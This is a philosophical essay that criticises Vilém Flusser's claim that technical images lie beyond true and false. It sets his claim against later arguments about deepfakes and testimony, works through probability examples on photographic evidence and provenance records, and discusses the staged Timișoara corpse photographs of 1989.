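Whether a picture is genuine matters to anyone who uses it to find out if something happened, although a genuine picture can mislead as badly as a fake. By 1985, Flusser had decided that true and false were the wrong categories for technical images and that people should stop asking which pictures are genuine. His examples of questions that "are not good questions" included whether a politician on television might be an actor. If he was right, some people in the detection experiments were wasting their time when they searched videos for signs of AI.

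This view is surprising from Flusser. *Deception and the “Magic” of “Technical Images” According to Flusser* treats his theory as largely a theory of deception, and his 1983 book on photography does read that way, since he mainly complains there that people mistake coded pictures for windows on the world. But a photograph can't deceive anyone if nothing about it can be true or false.

### A house and an unbuilt aeroplane

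The argument comes in "To Envision" and "To Signify", two chapters of *Into the Universe of Technical Images*. Flusser starts from a distinction that most people would accept. A photograph of a house is a depiction, because it shows something that exists, while a computer image of an aeroplane that nobody has built is a model of something that could exist. He tries to say what the difference consists in. Perhaps the photographer discovered the house and the computer operator invented the aeroplane. Or perhaps the house caused the photograph, while the aeroplane will be a result of the image. He rejects each version and then describes how the two people work:

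1. The photographer pictures a house as houses seem to be in the world outside. The operator pictures an aeroplane as one might find it there.
2. Each of them picks up an apparatus to turn this vision into concepts. The photographer's concepts include perspective and shutter speed, and the operator's include aerodynamic equations and production costs.
3. The apparatus does the calculations automatically, its user presses a key, and an image appears.
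4. The same power is at work in both cases, so both images are models. The photographer has shown the house "not as it actually is but as it should be".

Flusser concludes from this that technical images are projections. A traditional image is like a mirror, which catches meanings from the world and reflects them on a wall. A technical image catches photons or electrons, which mean nothing, and gives them a meaning. He compares technical images to headlights, lighthouses and signposts, and those around him in 1985 to outstretched index fingers giving orders. A critic should therefore ask what purpose a picture of a house serves, not whether the house exists. In *Vilém Flusser interviewed by Miklós Peternák*, a 1988 conversation, he advises television viewers to ask from what point of view someone is projecting the picture. He says that those who ask what it depicts become its victims.

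The four steps describe the two people's work fairly, but they leave out the light that travels from the house to the camera. If a storm knocks the chimney off the house an hour before the photographer arrives, the photograph will show a house without a chimney, whatever the photographer had in mind. A storm can change the aeroplane on the screen only if the operator hears about it and alters the drawing. This is Walton's test for photographs again, and Flusser has no answer to it. He grants that a house in the street and an unbuilt aeroplane exist in different ways, and denies only that this makes the pictures different in kind. The chimney example suggests that the pictures do differ in kind.

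Flusser says that the house did not cause the photograph in the way that a dog's paw causes a track in the snow. His only support for this is a bracketed doubt about whether it makes sense to talk about causes in a universe of particles. The rest of the passage relies on two more bracketed doubts, about how the house looks in reality and whether discovery differs from invention. But his own account of photographs depends on causes. In the previous chapter he writes that a photograph shows a chemist how particular molecules of a silver compound reacted to particular photons, and he calls images that people read in this way objective depictions of events. The photons came off the house, and they would have arrived in a different pattern if the chimney had been standing.

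Flusser had once come close to admitting this. Restuccia (2017), in *Le immagini al potere*, quotes a 1982 essay on Lebanon in which Flusser accepts that concrete events show through images but adds that this isn't what matters. That is a much weaker claim than the one he made three years later.

Calling a photograph a model wouldn't settle whether it matters that the photograph is genuine. Engineers model an aeroplane to find out whether it would fly, so they care whether their equations are right. Flusser chose the comparisons with signposts and lighthouses because both direct people, but they do so well only if they fit the place they stand in. A signpost can point the wrong way, and a lighthouse built on the wrong headland will wreck ships.

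The word "model" also doesn't separate technical images from older ones. Mark Poster, who wrote the introduction to the English translation of Flusser's book, finds Flusser least convincing when he draws a sharp divide between photographs and prehistoric pictures. Poster points out that one could call cave paintings models too, and that photographs had a mimetic quality at least until digital technology arrived. Flusser himself supports the first point in his chapter on traditional images, where he says the painted bulls at Lascaux served as models for hunting bulls.

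### Illusions made of dots

Flusser's deeper reason for giving up the distinction between true and false comes from what he took physics to imply. He was writing at a wooden table which, on close inspection, is mostly empty space. He thinks it would be pointless to call its solidity an illusion, since people made solid tables long before anyone had a theory of particles. The evening before, he had watched Mozart's *Così fan tutte* on television. Because the television picture could not have existed without that theory, he says he hallucinated the opera, though he also calls it a concrete experience. He then argues that science has dissolved everything into particles, so everything is in some sense an illusion, and people should sort images into concrete and abstract instead of true and false.

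The premise about the television set is correct, but it has nothing to do with the singers. If the soprano had missed an entrance, viewers at home would have noticed. Similarly, building a telescope may require a theory, but the moons of Jupiter seen through it are still real.

Flusser had held such views for a long time. In The Brooklyn Rail's *Vilém Flusser*, Schwendener describes "On Fiction", a newspaper essay he published in Brazil in 1966, in which he already uses a table as an example. The table is an industrial product, a work of art and an electromagnetic field, and Flusser asks which of these descriptions is true. One possible answer he considers is that the table is the sum of all the fictions that shape it. Schwendener asks whether the relativism of Flusser's generation of thinkers helped bring about "post-truth" politics, and answers that it did, in the same way that people have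 put the internet to bad uses.

That may overrate the influence of philosophers. It also confuses a politician's dismissal of a genuine recording as fake with abandoning the distinction between genuine and fake. The denial works only on people who still care about that distinction, so it would fail with an audience that had taken Flusser's advice to drop it.

In his 1991 essay "Digital Apparition", Flusser asks why people distrust the alternative worlds that computers draw. One answer is that people made these worlds themselves, whereas the ordinary world is given. Another is that they are like art, which is beautiful but a lie. He replies by asking, "Is there anything that does not deceive?" He argues that physicists have broken up the given world into scattered points, like those that make up the computer worlds, so the two differ only in how densely the points lie. If computers could pack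 the points as tightly, their worlds would be as real as ours, or ours would be as ghostly as theirs. We would then have to judge them by beauty instead of truth.

People usually want to know whether what a picture shows really happened, and they can't work that out from its density. A photograph of a flooded street and a generated picture of one can have exactly the same number of pixels, but someone with a cellar in that street wants to know whether it has flooded. Flusser still has a point about the picture as an object, because the generated one exists as fully as the photograph and can frighten people just as much.

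### Should critics open the black box?

In 1983 Flusser wanted critics to "whiten" the black box, but in "To Envision" he writes that anyone who asks about the power to make technical images must let the box remain "black". Engineers can explain how a television works, but their explanation ends with electrons hitting a screen. That explanation is the same for every programme, and he finds it banal. A physicist looking closely enough at *Così fan tutte* would see only the traces of electrons. Viewers have to keep their distance and be superficial to see the opera.

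One chapter later he asks critics to analyse an image's program and the intention behind it. The two instructions are compatible if he means two different boxes. A critic can leave the electronics alone and still ask why a broadcaster showed Mozart that evening and what it hoped viewers would do. The method he proposed in 1983 also dealt more with intentions than with optics. He may also have changed his mind about how much a critic needs to know, since the preface to the later book calls it a "continuation and amendment" of the earlier one.

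This division of labour works for an opera, but not when somebody wants to know what a picture has recorded. A Samsung phone owner who wonders whether a crater was visible that night needs to know that a network can add craters. Knowing Samsung's purpose, which was presumably to please people who photograph the moon, doesn't help. Here the critic has to examine the mechanism inside the black box.

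Flusser also makes it hard to see where an analysis of intentions should stop. In "To Touch", an earlier chapter, he rejects the idea that programmers are responsible for how people behave. If the inventor of his typewriter were responsible for the texts he wrote on it, he argues, then something would have to be responsible for the inventor, who was the product of a game of chance with genes, and the search would end with a superhuman programmer. He finds this absurd and concludes that nobody is in control. Yet about twenty pages later he expects critics to analyze intentions by looking for the bow that shot the arrow.

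In practice a critic would stop at somebody who could have acted differently, such as the editor who chose a picture for the front page. But then the critic has to find out who chose it, what they knew about it and whom they wanted to influence. These are questions of fact, as is whether a political party paid for a poster. So critics who read the program, as Flusser wants, still have to tell true claims from false ones. Some of their evidence will be letters, recordings and photographs, and they have to check that these are genuine.

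### What recordings do for testimony

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep such testimony honest in two ways, which she calls acute correction and passive regulation. In acute correction, a recording settles a dispute between people who give different accounts. If a minister denies having promised a contract to a donor, a tape of the conversation can show whether the minister is lying. In passive regulation, people speak more carefully, even when nobody plays a recording, because they know that someone may have recorded the event they are describing or may be recording them now.

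Rini thinks that the second effect is easy to overlook and that deepfakes threaten it too. People who no longer expect recordings to settle anything have less reason to be careful about what they say. Testimony would then become less reliable, even about events that nobody filmed or faked. This could happen even if few people believed any particular deepfake, so her worry differs from the usual one that viewers will be fooled.

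The minister's case raises nearly the same question that Flusser dismissed. Anyone who wants to know whether the minister made the promise has to ask whether the voice on the tape is the minister's or an imitator's. Flusser could say that a critic should ask who released the tape and why. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't establish whether the minister made the promise, because a rival may release a genuine tape for bad motives.

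Rini's argument is weaker as a prediction. People judged testimony and punished liars for thousands of years before anyone could record a voice, so losing recordings as a backstop would not return everyone to ignorance. It might still do a good deal of harm to institutions that have come to depend on them, and that would be enough to support Rini's claim.

### How much can a picture tell?

Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), argues that deepfakes do harm by reducing how much information videos carry. A video carries information about an event if people are more likely to see such a video when the event happened than when it didn't. Deepfakes make people more likely to see one when it didn't happen. All such videos, including genuine ones, then carry less information unless viewers can tell which are genuine.

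The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a viewer hears of a flood in a distant town and thinks it as likely as not that the report is true. If the flood happened, there is a probability of 0.5 that a picture of it reaches the viewer. If it didn't, a fake reaches the viewer with probability $f$. After seeing a picture, the viewer should believe in the flood to this degree:

$$P(\text{flood}\mid\text{picture})=\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times f}$$

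Seeing the picture raises belief from 0.5 to 0.98 when faking is difficult and $f$ is 0.01, but only to 0.67 when faking is easy and $f$ is 0.25. In the second case, a reasonable person would hesitate to act on one picture alone, even if they had never come across a fake and the genuine pictures were as good as before.

Looking closely helps a little. With the error rates Tan and colleagues measured for photographs, belief would rise from 0.67 to 0.79 if the viewer judged the picture real and fall to 0.53 if the viewer judged it synthetic. A second picture would raise belief from 0.67 to 0.80 without any inspection if it came from an independent source, but a forger could have made both.

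After he gave up the distinction between depictions and models, Flusser proposed sorting technical images by information too, but by information he meant novelty. He learned almost nothing from a photograph of the cathedral in Florence because he had seen so many like it. In Fallis's sense, a similar photograph taken the morning after an earthquake could be very informative to someone who wants to know whether the dome is still there.

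Signed provenance records ought to repair some of the damage, and in this example they do, at a price. Keep $f$ at 0.25. Suppose that a picture with a record reaches the viewer with probability 0.4 if the flood happened, out of the total of 0.5, and with probability 0.05 if it didn't, out of the total of 0.25. (A fake might have a valid record because somebody pointed a camera at a screen.) For 1,000 reported floods, half of them real, the results are:

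| What reaches the viewer | Flood happened | No flood | Probability that the flood happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with a record | 200 | 25 | 0.89 |
| Picture without a record | 50 | 100 | 0.33 |
| No picture | 250 | 375 | 0.40 |

A record raises belief in a flood from 0.67 to 0.89. But 50 of the 250 genuine pictures have no record, and belief in those floods drops to 0.33, lower than both the 0.5 the viewer started with and the 0.40 for floods with no picture. If the viewer reasons like this, someone with a genuine picture but no record would do better to describe the flood and keep the picture private.

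How much a missing record counts against a picture depends on how common records are. In the early days of such a system, a picture with a record might reach the viewer with probability 0.05 for a real flood and 0.005 for an invented one. After seeing a picture without a record, the viewer would then believe in the flood with probability 0.65, hardly less than before. As more cameras sign their pictures, a missing record becomes harder to explain innocently, so fewer honest people are doubted for lacking one, but each of them loses more credibility. C2PA says it doesn't want this two-tier system, but it can arise even when viewers reason soundly and without prejudice. An editor can soften the effect by phoning the photographer when a record is missing instead of discarding the picture.

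### Who keeps the fakes out?

Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that much of the alarm about deepfakes rests on a mistake about why people could trust recordings. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), he argues that recordings gave people knowledge because of social practices in which people enforced norms about how to make, edit and publish them, and not just because of how cameras work. Photographers manipulated pictures long before deepfakes, so the danger isn't as new as writers on the subject often suppose. He doesn't deny that deepfakes cause harm, but he thinks the proposed solutions put too much faith in technology when the problem lies in how people organise their inquiries.

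The calculation above is more accurate if $f$ is estimated for each source rather than for image generators in general. A newspaper that sacks photographers for faking may have an $f$ of 0.01 while an anonymous account has an $f$ of 0.25, even if both use the same software. Readers who know where a picture comes from can use the right figure, but those who see both pictures in one feed, with the sources in small type, are more likely to use an average that is unfair to the newspaper.

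The historical part of the argument is less reassuring, because faking a convincing photograph used to take skill and time, and faking a convincing video took a film studio. Norms that restrained a few skilled people may not restrain everyone with a phone. Habgood-Coote could rightly reply that practices can change too, but they may change more slowly than the software.

Habgood-Coote and Flusser both deny that the camera by itself guarantees anything, but they disagree about whether it matters if a picture is true. Flusser considers it superfluous to distinguish true pictures from false ones. The practices that Habgood-Coote describes exist to keep false pictures out and to catch the people who make them. Editors who sack people for faking pictures are relying on the distinction that Flusser considers superfluous.

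### The bodies at Timișoara

In December 1989 the Romanian police fired on demonstrators in the city of Timișoara. On the 22nd, the day the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital, news agencies in neighbouring countries reported mass graves and sent out the first photographs. Restuccia describes the best-known photograph, in which bodies lie in a row, some cut open and sewn up again, and a baby lies on a woman's belly. It shows only about fifteen dead, so viewers could imagine thousands more outside the frame. An Italian newspaper reported 4,700 victims. Outrage at the news set off a hunt for members of the secret police.

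In March 1990 students went from door to door in Timișoara and counted 147 dead and 334 injured on both sides. On 4 April the French newspaper *Libération* reported that the bodies in the pictures were people who had died of natural causes, not in the shooting, and that somebody had dug them up from the paupers' cemetery. The woman and the baby were not related. A man had laid the baby on her out of decency, to avoid putting it on the ground.

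Three days later Flusser spoke in Budapest at a symposium on television's role in the revolution. Monoskop's *The Media Are With Us* lists his lecture as "Television Image and Political Space in the Light of the Romanian Revolution". He argued that people used to take pictures so that they could look again at what had happened. Later, things began to happen so that there would be pictures of them, and in Romania the pictures had started to bring events about. He asked the audience to imagine television taking control in the United States, which he thought would mean imagining the end of history. According to van der Meulen, he saw Ceaușescu's fall as almost apocalyptic evidence that a culture of images had defeated the culture of texts.

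In one of his essays on Romania from the same year, quoted by Restuccia, Flusser says that it makes no sense to ask whether the corpses on television were imaginary or real. For him, the concrete fact is what is in the image, and everything else is metaphysics. Another essay bases this on a German pun: what is *wirklich* (real) is what *wirkt* (has an effect). But an effect on viewers can be real when its supposed cause is not. The hunt for secret policemen and the shooting took place, but the death toll was not 4,700. Students established this by knocking on doors, without having to settle any question of metaphysics.

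In *On the Death of Politics*, a talk he gave in Mannheim that November, Flusser compares the pictures with Nazi propaganda. He says Goebbels had to repeat a lie every day for years to make it almost believable, whereas the television images of the corpses convinced people instantly because they were "neither truth nor lie". He adds that such images can make people doubt reality but not the images themselves. However, journalists had by then been publicly doubting the corpse pictures for seven months.

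Still, his description of the photographs is half right. They showed real corpses, and Restuccia says nobody had retouched them. The problem was the story that came with them, and calling them fakes would miss that. Restuccia concludes that no picture is false in itself, and that these became false when people presented them as something they were not. That seems the best way to put it, and it keeps the word "false", which Flusser wanted to drop. Barthes could have agreed, since the bodies were really there.

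In the flood example, $f$ is the probability that a convincing picture appears although the event didn't happen. The Timișoara case shows that $f$ must include genuine pictures of something else as well as generated ones. If fakes contribute 0.01 to $f$ and old or wrongly captioned photographs contribute 0.24, belief still rises only to 0.67. A classifier that caught every generated picture would barely change this. A signed record from a camera at Timișoara could have given the correct city and day, but it wouldn't have revealed that the bodies came from the paupers' cemetery.

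For pictures of this kind, Flusser's questions are better than a test for authenticity. A reporter who had asked in December 1989 why the photographer stood so close, who had arranged the bodies and who gained from the figure of 4,700 would have known what to investigate. The questions alone wouldn't have produced the answer, because a photographer may crop a picture of a real massacre just as tightly.

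Flusser was also right that people behave differently when they expect a picture. His example in one of the Romanian essays is a wedding, where the couple know the photographer is there and act as if on a stage. Restuccia gives a better example from the revolution itself. When the Romanian prime minister resigned, state television's cameras failed, so he had to resign a second time for the broadcast. An amateur happened to be filming. The official pictures showed the real prime minister, but he was acting out his resignation.

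Harun Farocki, a friend of Flusser's, and Andrei Ujică used that footage in their film *Videograms of a Revolution* (1992), which combines official broadcasts with amateur recordings. The film shows people with cameras in the squares and at the windows, which makes it an excellent example of what Flusser meant by whitening the box. The example depends on the amateur's recording being genuine, because viewers could not otherwise tell that the resignation on television was the second one.
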